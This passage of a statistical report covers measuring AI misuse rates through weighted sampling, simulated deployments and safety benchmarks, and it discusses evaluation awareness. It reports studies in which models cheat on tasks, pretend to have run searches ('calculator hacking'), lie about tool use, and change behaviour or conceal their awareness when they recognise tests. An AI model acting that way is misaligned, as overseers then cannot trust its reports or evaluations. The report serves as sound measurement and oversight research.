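This is the same at γ = 0 (a simple random sample) and γ = 1, and lowest at γ = 0.5. The number of positives determines the precision only when every conversation is equally likely to be selected.

A better classifier reduces error more than extra oversampling does. If the top-scoring 1% of traffic contained 90% of all misuse, the best allocation of 100,000 labels would give a relative standard error of 11%, with about three quarters of the variance coming from the 10% of misuse outside that top 1%. If the top 1% contained 99% of misuse, the relative standard error would be 5%. An oversampled audit combined with an unlimited benchmark reached a similar 6.3% in the same example, but only by assuming that the benchmark overstates misuse equally in every stratum,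 which an audit with the better classifier does not require.

### Weighted samples in practice

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, has used this kind of sampling every day for over a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system. It estimates prevalence, which they define as the share of user views that went to content violating a given policy on a given day. A post that nobody sees therefore counts for nothing. Each post gets a sampling weight

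w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

where C is its number of views, s is a risk score from a safety classifier, and ν, γ and ε are settings. Pinterest sets ν and γ to 1. The small constant ε keeps low-scoring posts within reach of the sample, and new posts without a score get that day's median. A language model then labels the selected posts.

The risk score affects only which posts the language model reviews. If Pinterest changes its classifiers, the intervals may widen, but the reweighting keeps the estimate comparable with earlier ones. Pinterest can also use the same daily sample to estimate prevalence separately by country, part of the app and age of content. It has made public how the system works but keeps the actual prevalence of sensitive violations confidential.

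Dobi and colleagues advise raising γ to find more positives, as long as the effective sample size, which falls as weights become more uneven, stays above a minimum. In their simulations, values between 0.5 and 2 worked well. The invented example suggests more caution. If the score were an accurate probability, 0.5 would be best and 1 would gain nothing. But a real score may vary much less than the true risk, and then a higher γ could be right. An auditor can check this more safely by comparing the standard errors from a pilot than by counting positives.

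Another approach uses the scores to predict outcomes. *Uncertainty Estimation For Community Standards Violation In Online Social Networks* (2020) considers a platform that has classifier scores for every item but true labels for only a few. An analyst could use the labelled items to estimate how often content with a given score breaks the rules, then average these predicted rates over all items. This outcome-model estimator would be biased if the predicted rates were wrong.

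AI developers could use the same methods on their own logs. OpenAI's main published study sampled conversations uniformly. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations, then correcting for the oversampling, to find failures too rare to appear in a uniform sample. OpenAI has also described a tool called LASER, which combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to find high-value data for safety evaluation. Such a tool can find many failures, but estimating a rate from them requires a record of each item's chance of selection.

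### Traffic outside the sample

An auditor knows selection probabilities only for logged conversations. Conversations missing from the logs have a selection probability of zero, and no weight can correct for that. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT data from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out Temporary Chats, employee traffic, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API (through which other companies build on the models), and the coding tool Codex. They also left out conversations with file attachments, for technical reasons.

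Some of these gaps could hide a lot of misuse. Someone planning a fraud has an obvious reason to use a temporary chat, refuse data sharing or delete the conversation afterwards. Misuse may be rarer among enterprise customers, whose employers can often see what they do. If a share u of traffic is missing and misuse is k times as common there as in the rest, the true rate is

1 − u + uk

times the measured one. If 20% of traffic is missing and misuse is three times as common there, the true rate is 1.4 times the measured rate. Labelling more of the visible conversations doesn't reduce this error.

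An audit of complete logs from March gives an unbiased estimate for March, but applying it to April requires an assumption about how traffic changed. Users may learn to phrase their requests so that the classifier gives them low scores. Suppose half of the attack-like misuse in the invented example moved into ordinary-looking conversations, and the auditor kept the old allocation. The estimate would stay unbiased, but its relative standard error would rise from 15% to 23%. If the auditor had been ignoring low-scoring conversations, the measured rate would fall even though the true rate stayed the same.

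### How OpenAI simulated its deployments

A developer can't audit a model's traffic before releasing the model, so Williams and colleagues tried to forecast what such an audit would find. They sampled user messages uniformly from recent ChatGPT conversations, replayed each conversation up to the sampled message, and had the new model reply. Graders built on GPT-5 Thinking labelled the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers used the share of replies in each category as the forecast. After release, they ran the same graders on the model's real traffic.

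The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Eleven of its 20 categories concern disallowed content and are the nearest published proxy for misuse. The other nine concern misaligned actions or awareness of being tested.

The disallowed-content categories are based on what the model wrote, whatever the user intended, so a hateful reply to an innocent question counts. Two of them, mental health and emotional reliance, cover replies that harm the user, such as by reinforcing a delusion. The violent and non-violent wrongdoing categories are the closest to misuse. They cover replies that comply with requests about violent harm or other illegal conduct. All rates are per assistant turn, not per conversation.

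The researchers made their forecasts for the earlier launches retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the production results until April 21, so the team made its final forecasts without seeing them, although the model was already in use.

### How accurate the forecasts were

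Across 60 pairs of categories and launches, forecasts and production rates had a correlation of 0.91 on the log scale. A high correlation is easy to get here because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, so almost any sensible forecast would get the order roughly right. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's production rates.

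The researchers had registered the hypothesis that simulation would beat the previous model's rates. The final test did not support it (p = 0.66). Simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but was slightly worse on average. The registered data had given p = 0.20, but they contained a typing error that favoured simulation, listing GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

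The overall score depends heavily on common categories that have nothing to do with misuse, such as fabricated facts and lying about tools. The simulation beat the previous rate in seven of the eleven disallowed-content categories, but their total scores across all eleven were almost tied. The simulation's biggest loss was on harassment, where it forecast 36.5 cases per 100,000 turns. GPT-5.2's rate of 56.0 was closer to the production rate of 63.4.

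Simulation looked better where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It predicted the direction correctly in 84% of those cases across the launches, and for GPT-5.4 it was more accurate than the previous rate in 8 of 11 such categories. It was more accurate in only 3 of the 9 categories where GPT-5.4's rate had changed less. This split puts the previous rate at a disadvantage, because a forecast of no change has to be off by at least 1.5-fold in the first group, and a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change. Still, a developer deciding whether to release a model probably cares most about large increases, which the previous rate can never predict.

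### Separating the two shifts

A forecast can fail because users of the new model have different conversations (covariate shift) or because the model behaves differently in the simulation than in production (outcome shift).

Williams and colleagues measured the effects of the conversations and the simulation separately by replaying GPT-5.4 on prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic and from its own. They isolated the effect of the conversations by comparing GPT-5.4's replies to the two sets of prefixes. They isolated the effect of the simulation by comparing its replies when replayed on its own traffic with what it had actually done there.

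The simulation caused the largest errors. Without simulation error, the worst error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. The worst actual error was 21-fold, on "calculator hacking", where the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and found 35.2. Calculator hacking is a misaligned action rather than misuse, and it depends on tools, which are hard to simulate.

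In theory, the outcome shift should have been zero, because the same model and grader handled the same prefixes in the simulation and in ChatGPT. The researchers suspect that it was nonzero mainly because the simulation used a different sampling pipeline from the one that serves ChatGPT, which they say they have since fixed. A simulation therefore has to match the software around the model as well as the prefixes.

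To test simulated tool use, the team used about 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI employees using Codex. One language model simulated the tools' responses, and another tried to pick the real trajectory from a pair of one real and one simulated. When the tool simulator had little information, the simulated trajectories passed as real 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave it a copy of the codebase, a database of past tool responses, read-only network access and the original trajectory, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% that perfect imitation would give.

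The 2.5-fold limit on the effect of changed conversations comes from a single launch. GPT-5.4's own prefixes date from 7 to 21 days after its release, so they reflect only users' first reactions. Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show the method would still work after a sudden large jump in a model's capabilities. A new tool could attract requests that appear in no earlier conversation, and the overlap assumption would then fail.

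### Drift within a deployment

Rates can also change while the model stays the same. When Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates, the median variation within one model's deployment was larger than the median difference between successive models, but the largest changes came from switching models. OpenAI also edited system prompts and made other adjustments during these deployments, so users didn't necessarily cause the variation within a deployment.

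This means an audit of one week's traffic can give a poor estimate for the whole deployment, however many conversations the sample contains. It also suggests using the most recent traffic for simulations. The study drew its prefixes from long windows to smooth out seasonal changes, but the researchers now think recent data may have been the better choice.

### Replaying public conversations

Outsiders can't replay ChatGPT's private traffic, so the researchers also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, with each of three models. The resulting forecasts differed from production rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

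*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and found a correlation of 0.65 between forecasts and production rates. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the true rate. If the errors are roughly normal on the log scale, that implies a τ of about 1.2, so a WildChat forecast carries as much information as 0.7 positives.

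This figure mixes chat failures with failures that depend on tools, and forecasts from WildChat were much less accurate for the latter. Errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most connected with agents as in the rest. That isn't surprising, since people had these conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. For ordinary disallowed content, a WildChat forecast is probably worth more than 0.7 positives.

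### What a forecast is worth

Outside knowledge of a rate is worth 1/τ² positives, where τ is its typical error on the log scale. Williams and colleagues list forecasts and production rates for nine disallowed-content categories at three launches, which gives 27 pairs. For each pair, we can take the logarithm of the production rate divided by the forecast and square it. The squares add up to 10.35, so

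τ = √(10.35 / 27) = 0.62

and a forecast is worth about 2.6 positives. The two wrongdoing categories on their own also give 0.62, though from only six pairs.

| Launch | τ for the simulation | Worth in positives | τ for the previous model's rate | Worth in positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.43 | 5.5 | 1.20 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.83 | 1.4 | 0.49 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.53 | 3.6 | 0.69 | 2.1 |
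| All three | 0.62 | 2.6 | 0.85 | 1.4 |

The simulation's overall advantage over the previous rate depends on extremism, the rarest category, whose production rate rose 18-fold between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, from 0.1 per 100,000. Without extremism, τ is 0.59 for the simulation and 0.55 for the previous rate. For the other categories, a developer would have done about as well by assuming that the rates would not change.

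#### Noise and bias in the errors

Some of the 0.62 is sampling noise. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives a formula for it. If the production sample contains a positives and the simulation contains b, noise alone gives the logarithm of their ratio a variance of about

1/a + 1/b

The gap between forecast and production rates can be large. For self-harm with GPT-5.2, the forecast was 1.3 per 100,000, probably based on two or three simulated positives, while the production rate was 5.0 per 100,000.

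If each simulation had about 200,000 replies, noise accounts for 0.15 of the average squared error of 0.38. (Williams and colleagues studied test awareness using GPT-5.2 simulations with 224,000 to 300,000 replies.) Subtracting all the noise lowers τ to 0.48 and makes a forecast worth about 4.3 positives. But simulation noise is part of the forecast's error, and the developer can reduce it only by replaying more conversations. Subtracting only the noise in the production sample gives 3.1 positives, which is a fairer value for the forecasts as the researchers made them.

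The forecasts were also too low. Production rates averaged 1.33, 1.42 and 1.34 times the forecast at the three launches (geometric means). The bias is steady enough to correct. If we scale up the forecasts for each launch by the average bias at the other two, τ falls from 0.62 to 0.54, and a forecast carries as much information as 3.5 positives.

The correction has the same form as a weakly aligned source with one unknown parameter. When the developer had to estimate that parameter from the audit itself, pooling did not improve the estimate of the overall rate. Here the estimate comes from other launches, so it uses none of the audit's positives. Under the most favourable reading of these data, correcting the bias and removing all the noise gives about 7 positives.

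#### Adding a forecast to an audit

How much 2.6 positives help depends on how many the audit already has. The table uses GPT-5.4's production rates.

| Category | Rate per 100,000 | Positives in 700,000 turns | Positives in 10,000 turns | Relative standard error, 10,000 turns | With the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 771 | 11.0 | 30% | 27% |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 444 | 6.3 | 40% | 33% |
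| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 111 | 1.6 | 79% | 49% |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 26 | 0.4 | 164% | 58% |

Adding the forecast to OpenAI's own sample of 700,000 would reduce the variance by 2% for violent wrongdoing and by only 9% even for self-harm. For an outside auditor with 10,000 labelled turns, it would cut the variance for violent wrongdoing by 62%, although the estimate would still be rough, with a relative standard error of 49%. The auditor would also depend on the developer to publish its forecasts and to define the categories the same way the auditor does.

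Before release there are no positives to count, but the forecast provides about as much information as a small audit that finds 2.6 positives. Finding that many would take an audit of about 16,000 turns for violent wrongdoing, 4,000 for harassment and 70,000 for self-harm. A τ of 0.62 means that the true rate should fall within a factor of 3.4 of the forecast about 95% of the time. For a forecast of 15.9 per 100,000, that range is about 5 to 54. A developer could use this to rule out a tenfold increase, but not a doubling.

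These values apply only to behaviour common enough to show up in the simulation. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its experiments can't measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. For rarer behaviour, the simulation would usually find nothing, and τ would be meaningless.

### Forecasts since the study

A developer can trust a value of τ only if its forecasting method stays roughly the same, and OpenAI has kept changing its method. By the time it published the GPT-5.6 system card in July 2026, it had changed the simulation too much to fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, so the record of checked forecasts still ends with GPT-5.4.

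The changes may have improved the forecasts. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own traffic, the median error for disallowed content was 1.2-fold, and the company judged most errors consistent with noise. If such errors are normal on the log scale, a median of 1.2-fold implies a τ of about 0.27, equivalent to 14 positives. Real forecasts would be less accurate because conversations also change between models.

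OpenAI now mainly reports how much it expects a rate to rise or fall, based on a comparison of simulations of the old and new models. Any error that affects both simulations equally cancels out. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the main model in that release, the comparison predicted 40% more disallowed sexual content than for GPT-5.5, and about the same amount of disallowed content overall.

Multiplying the previous model's production rate by the ratio of the two simulated rates gives a forecast of the new model's production rate. For the 27 earlier pairs, this forecast has a τ of 0.73, which is better than using the previous model's rate alone (0.85) but worse than the direct forecast (0.62). Without extremism, its τ is 0.56, and the three methods are about equally accurate.

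OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares two models on 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for seriously misaligned actions, 53% fewer than the 73 GPT-5.6 Sol received. If we treat the two counts as independent, the 95% interval for this reduction is about 30% to 69%. OpenAI warns against reading these numbers as a direct measure of safety in external use, because its employees' traffic differs from its customers'.

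## Whether safety benchmarks differ from deployment by a known shift

Simulated deployments start from real conversations, yet each of OpenAI's forecasts was only about as informative as 2.6 positives. Safety benchmarks are further from real traffic because someone chose or wrote their prompts. To pool a benchmark with an audit, an analyst needs the density ratio between the two, or at least a formula for that ratio whose parameters stay the same across models.

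### How prompts get into a benchmark

A survey statistician can calculate a density ratio because the sample comes from a sampling frame, a list of the whole population with each person's chance of selection. An auditor who oversamples risky conversations also knows each one's chance of selection, but benchmark authors usually don't have this information. When Sun and colleagues turned 144 violation cases into prompts for phone agents, nobody set the chance that a given request would be included, so their procedure doesn't show how much more common a request is in the collection than among phone users.

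An analyst could try to estimate the ratio by comparing texts. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used collections of harmful requests, with 9,089 user queries from a public set of chats. On a measure of shared vocabulary, benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but 0.057 to the real queries. A neural measure gave almost the same figures. The two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the queries, so combining them would not produce a set that resembles real traffic much more closely.

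But the queries show ordinary use, and for misuse the relevant comparison is with real attacks. An adversarial benchmark could differ greatly from ordinary use but closely resemble those attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

A benchmark may omit some kinds of misuse altogether, and then the overlap requirement fails. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reviews 210 benchmarks and finds that 170 test only predefined risks, such as jailbreaks with fixed prompts. Another 33 search for new examples of expected risks, and two search for unforeseen failures. Only 72 of the 210 state which risks they leave out, so an analyst using one of the others may not notice that a stratum is empty.

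Published results are often too coarse to reweight. In the same review, 166 benchmarks report only or mainly the proportion of responses that pass or fail. Kaur looked at nine public disclosures about leading models and found just one harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator.

Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 gives exact counts, but not enough to calculate the rate of harmful responses. On 4 of 328 prompts, the model gave a response that graders judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but published only the number of prompts with at least one such response. Between 4 and 20 responses could have been harmful, so the rate per response is between 0.2% and 1.2%. Estimating misuse per turn requires the rate per response, because a user normally receives one reply per turn.

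### Prompts kept because a model failed on them

If a developer builds a benchmark from prompts that a model failed on, as OpenAI did for its Challenging Prompts, the shift between the benchmark and deployment depends on the model being tested.

Suppose real attempts come in two equally common types, A and B. The old model complies with 20% of type A and 2% of type B, or 11% overall. A developer samples attempts and builds a benchmark from those on which the old model complied. About 91% of the benchmark is type A. If the developer runs the old model on it again, the model complies with 18.4% of the prompts, 1.7 times its rate in traffic.

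The developer then releases a new model with the opposite weakness, which complies with 2% of type A and 20% of type B. Its compliance rate is still 11% in traffic but only 3.6% on the benchmark. The ratio between the two rates has changed fivefold, although the prompts, users' behavior and the misuse rate have not changed. An analyst who applied the old ratio to the new benchmark result would report that misuse had fallen by 80%.

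If the developer had recorded which prompts were type A, stratifying by type would solve the problem. But the relevant types are those that distinguish the requests one model mishandles from the requests another mishandles, and nobody may have labels for them. Training makes the problem harder, because a developer that trains its next model to avoid the failures in its benchmark will probably reduce the failure rate more on the benchmark than in traffic.

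### The ratio in four deployments

A benchmark could still be useful if the ratio were stable in practice. This can be tested with data from Williams and colleagues, who list the share of unsafe responses on Challenging Prompts and the production rate for GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in nine categories of disallowed content. The table below shows the Challenging Prompts share divided by the production rate, as calculated for this report.

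| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 1,026 | 418 | 118 | 146 | 8.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 375 | 926 | 125 | 276 | 7.4 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 51 | 208 | 84 | 182 | 4.1 |
| Self-harm | 911 | 1,309 | 940 | 351 | 3.7 |
| Sexual content | 78 | 125 | 44 | 61 | 2.8 |
| Harassment | 753 | 418 | 339 | 331 | 2.3 |
| Violence | 1,182 | 1,283 | 798 | 1,234 | 1.6 |
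| Non-violent wrongdoing | 368 | 691 | 583 | 0 | – |
| Extremism | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

The ratios are large, as one would expect from a benchmark of hard requests, but their size would not matter if they were stable. For GPT-5.4 alone, they range from 61 to 1,234 among the categories with any benchmark failures, so no single shift fits all categories. The shift within each category also varies from model to model, except perhaps for violence and, after GPT-5, harassment.

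The benchmark and production rates sometimes moved in opposite directions. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, unsafe responses to the hate prompts fell from 11.7% to 2.1%, while the production rate rose from 11.4 to 17.8 per 100,000 turns. For extremism, none of the models failed on the benchmark, so no multiplier could convert the benchmark rate of zero into the production rates, which were 0.1 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5 and 4.6 for GPT-5.4.

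We can express this instability as a value of τ, the typical error on the log scale. Suppose that at each launch the developer makes a forecast by dividing the new model's benchmark rate by the previous model's ratio. The seven categories with no zeros give 21 forecasts.

| Forecast of the new model's production rate | τ | Worth in positives |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark rate divided by the previous ratio | 0.84 | 1.4 |
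| Simulated deployment | 0.62 | 2.6 |
| Previous model's production rate, unchanged | 0.57 | 3.1 |

A developer that used the benchmark this way would have forecast less accurately than one that ignored it and assumed nothing would change. The comparison is also biased in the benchmark's favour, because it leaves out the two categories in which at least one model had no benchmark failures.

Part of the error is sampling noise. One of Williams and colleagues' forecasts for non-violent wrongdoing implies that the category has roughly 300 prompts. If the other categories are of similar size, noise in the benchmark accounts for about a quarter of the average squared error. Removing this noise would lower τ to 0.72 and raise the benchmark's worth to 1.9 positives. Even a much larger set of the same kind of prompts would therefore do worse than assuming no change.

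Harassment is the clearest exception, with a τ of 0.36 for the benchmark and 0.48 for the previous rate. The benchmark also did slightly better for hate, at 0.90 compared with 0.94, but both forecasts were poor. With seven categories and three launches in each, one clear success could easily be luck, and a developer would have had no reason to pick harassment in advance.

### Fitting a formula to earlier launches

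Williams and colleagues used the benchmark in a more flexible way. For each category they assumed that

log(production rate) = α × log(benchmark rate) + β

and estimated α and β from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They then put GPT-5.4's benchmark rate into the formula to forecast its production rate. This is a shift model with two unknown parameters. If α is 1, production is a fixed fraction of the benchmark rate, as in the previous calculation. If α is 0, the benchmark score has no bearing on production.

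Each line has two parameters but is fitted to only three points. Recalculating the slopes from the published rates gives about 0.8 for non-violent wrongdoing and between 0.1 and 0.5 for five other categories. For violent wrongdoing the slope is −0.6, and for sexual content it is about −1.0. A slope of −1 means a model with twice as many failures on the benchmark should have half as many in production, which is hard to believe.

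GPT-5.4 had a higher rate of unsafe responses to the sexual-content prompts than GPT-5.2, 6.7% compared with 3.9%. Because the slope was negative, the formula predicted that the rate in production would fall from 88.7 to 53.9 per 100,000, but it rose to 110.2.

Benchmark counts of zero caused larger errors. GPT-5.4 had no failures on the non-violent wrongdoing prompts, and because zero has no logarithm, the researchers added half a failure before taking logs. The formula then extrapolated far below the range of the earlier data and forecast 0.7 per 100,000, a sixteenth of the actual 11.4. For extremism, all three earlier benchmark counts were zero. After the adjustment, the three rates could differ only if the number of prompts had changed, so the slope contained no information about the models' behaviour. The forecast was 0.1 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 4.6.

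Across all nine categories, the fitted formula has a τ of 1.64 for GPT-5.4 and is worth 0.4 positives, compared with 3.6 for the simulation and 2.1 for the previous rate. Without the two categories that had zeros, τ falls to 0.50 and the formula is worth about 4 positives. In the remaining seven categories, the simulation also improves to 7.7 positives and the previous rate to 5.4.

Simulation beat the formula in six of the nine categories and lost on harassment, self-harm and violence. On the study's registered measure of accuracy, the difference had a p-value of 0.047. The researchers don't treat that as confirmation of their hypothesis, because they found and corrected an error in the benchmark forecasts after seeing the results. The correction helped the benchmark, and the evidence of its disadvantage had been much stronger before (p = 0.006).

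The benchmark, Challenging Prompts, also predicted poorly whether a rate would rise or fall. In the 13 cases where a production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it got the direction right 7 times and simulation did so 12 times. Three of the benchmark's six misses were for extremism, where it predicted no change each time. Excluding those three cases, the benchmark was right in 7 of 10 and simulation in 9.

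#### One slope for every category

Li and colleagues advise using the smallest suitable family of shifts, which here might mean one slope for all the categories and a separate β for each. The common slope is about 0.23 when fitted to the eight categories that had any failures. With that slope, a tenfold fall in the benchmark rate predicts that the production rate will fall by a factor of only 1.7.

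This simpler model handles the zero much better, forecasting about 8 per 100,000 for non-violent wrongdoing. Over the eight categories, τ for GPT-5.4 drops from 1.09 with separate slopes to 0.46, which is slightly worse than the 0.40 from assuming no change. The model was chosen after seeing the data, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new data. Still, the result suggests that a developer might get more from a benchmark by keeping records over many launches and estimating only a few parameters from them.

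### When a model recognises a test

A model may also behave differently because it can recognise tests, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Suppose the same request for a fraud script appears in a benchmark and in user traffic. Both requests belong to the same stratum, but if the model recognises the test and refuses only the benchmark request, the stratum has a lower misuse rate in the benchmark than in traffic, which is an outcome shift. Reweighting can't correct this shift because it changes how much each prompt counts towards the average, not how the model answered.

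Tests are often easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked it to sort them into real use and evaluations. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the runs from each group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of production conversations. It relied mostly on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called solution.py. Simulated deployments had rates within a factor of 2.6 of production on this and two other measures of evaluation awareness.

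An analyst could try to correct for this by adding "looks like a test" to the recorded features and reweighting the benchmark to match traffic. If 1.1% of a benchmark's runs pass for real use, compared with 94.6% of traffic, each of those runs needs a weight of 86. In a benchmark of 2,000 prompts, 22 of them would carry about 95% of the total weight. If all the benchmark runs look like tests, there is no overlap with the traffic that looks real, and no weights can make the two match.

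The evaluations in that comparison tested coding, mathematics, scheming and cheating, so the figures may not apply to benchmarks of harmful requests. They are especially unlikely to apply to Challenging Prompts, because real users wrote those prompts. OpenAI makes the same point about the many evaluations it builds from production traffic. The unstable ratios in the earlier table therefore probably result more from how OpenAI selected the prompts than from models recognising them as tests.

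#### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test and still behave as usual, in which case evaluation awareness does not bias the estimate. The size and direction of any change in behaviour therefore matter more than how often a model recognises a test.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six AI models act as agents when they meet warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six made the right decision less often in safety evaluations than in comparable production situations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was testing changed success rates substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct or wrong. The models with the largest gaps most often stated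 a wrong objective themselves. The shift may therefore depend on what a model infers about each test, which would be hard to capture with one parameter per benchmark.

The effect can also change abruptly between versions of a model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a task that they could complete by cheating. In some runs, peralice added a line at the start of the prompt stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced the cheating rate from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1 and from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2. A developer who assumed that the effect was the same for both models would have multiplied Fable 5.2's rate without the line by 0.93 to predict its rate with the line, when the correct factor was about 0.2. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls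 the results very tentative.

Both studies concern agents' own conduct. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment closer to ordinary chat. The researchers rewrote 371 role-playing prompts to look more like messages from real users. A language model wrote seven versions of each prompt, and the researchers kept the one rated most like real use by a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity. They then gave the original and rewritten prompts to six models. On average, deceptive answers fell by 25 percentage points with the rewritten prompts, while honest answers and refusals each rose by about 13.

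Xiong and colleagues found that models looked worse on the test-like prompts, although their introduction raises the concern that benchmarks make models look more trustworthy than they are. The rewriting may also have changed more than the prompts' realism. In the paper's example, the original prompt is an instruction to play an employee who spreads rumours about a colleague and to answer a question in character. The rewritten version is a user's request for advice on how to undermine the colleague. A model might refuse the second and comply with the first because the requests differ, whether or not it detects a test. The probe also classed nearly three quarters of the rewritten prompts as test-like, which makes such a large change in behaviour harder to attribute to realism.

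#### Measuring awareness in newer models

Models can recognize an evaluation without mentioning it. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, UK government testers found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could identify evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned being in one in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them less often (72%) but mentioned being in one more often (11%). An analyst who relied on the models' written output would have concluded that awareness was falling.

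Stated suspicion has since become common in at least one model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic looked for signs inside the same model, and in 43% of its automated audit transcripts, a judge concluded that the model had privately treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how those choices changed. Without that estimate, an analyst doesn't know whether to adjust a benchmark result up or down.

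More realistic tests may avoid the problem. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built a test environment that produced runs models could not reliably distinguish from real deployment data. This removes one source of outcome shift, but the testers still choose the scenarios, so the results don't measure how often those scenarios arise in traffic.

### Multiplying compliance by prevalence

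*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* uses one formula for its estimates of how often models would fail in real use:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

This is an informal transport formula, with compliance taken from a benchmark and the category of harm as the only recorded feature.

The review's main example uses Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, with prevalences from WildChat. Two of its four results don't follow from the formula.

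| Category | Refusal rate | Share of WildChat | Published result, per 100,000 | Result from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 | 1.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,150 | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 120 | 901 |

The correct values are about 1.5 per 1,000 for violence and extremism and 9.0 per 1,000 for sexual content. Multiplying each category's compliance rate by the other's prevalence reproduces the published numbers exactly, so someone probably swapped two entries. The published numbers make violence and extremism look like the most frequent failure, when it should be sexual content. The review's general argument still holds, because the corrected frequencies differ by a factor of about 800 across categories that all have refusal rates above 80%.

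OpenAI's data allow a rough test of the formula. For GPT-5.4, multiplying the unsafe rate on Challenging Prompts by the WildChat prevalence predicts 0.7 cases per 100,000 turns for self-harm and 8 for hate, but the production rates were 3.7 and 39. It predicts 134 for violence and extremism together and 397 for sexual content, but the production rates were about 18 and 110. The predictions are five or six times too low for self-harm and hate, about seven times too high for violence and extremism, and about four times too high for sexual content.

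Over all four models, these forecasts have a τ of 1.5 and are worth 0.4 positives. The test is harsh because the two sets of categories match only loosely and OpenAI chose difficult prompts. But difficult prompts should push every forecast up, so they can't explain why two of the four are too low. The high forecasts are probably too high partly because WildChat's prevalence includes every message on a topic, even the many that ask for nothing forbidden.

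The formula is more useful for setting priorities than for estimating a rate. A developer whose model has equal refusal rates on two categories can use prevalence to judge which one probably causes more failures, if prevalence differs by much more than the formula's typical error, which is a factor of 4.5 when τ is 1.5.

### What a benchmark can establish on its own

None of this makes benchmarks worthless, and Kaur argues against critics who come close to that conclusion. Kaur's approach is to calculate how far a result should move a reader's beliefs. Suppose a model's failure rate on a kind of prompt is either p, which would be unacceptable, or half of that, which would be fine. If n independent prompts produce no failures, the odds of the unacceptable rate are multiplied by

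[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

With AdvBench's 520 prompts and a p of 1%, the likelihood ratio is 0.07, so a clean result lowers the odds of the unacceptable rate relative to the acceptable one by a factor of about 14. With a p of 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77, so a clean result is hardly any evidence against the unacceptable rate.

The number of prompts needed grows in proportion to 1/p. Changing the odds by a factor of ten takes 458 prompts when p is 1%, but about 46,000 when p is 0.01%. Below a certain rate, no benchmark of practical size can provide this kind of reassurance. Kaur puts that rate at about 1.4 per 100,000 for a benchmark of 100,000 prompts, if the goal is only to halve the odds.

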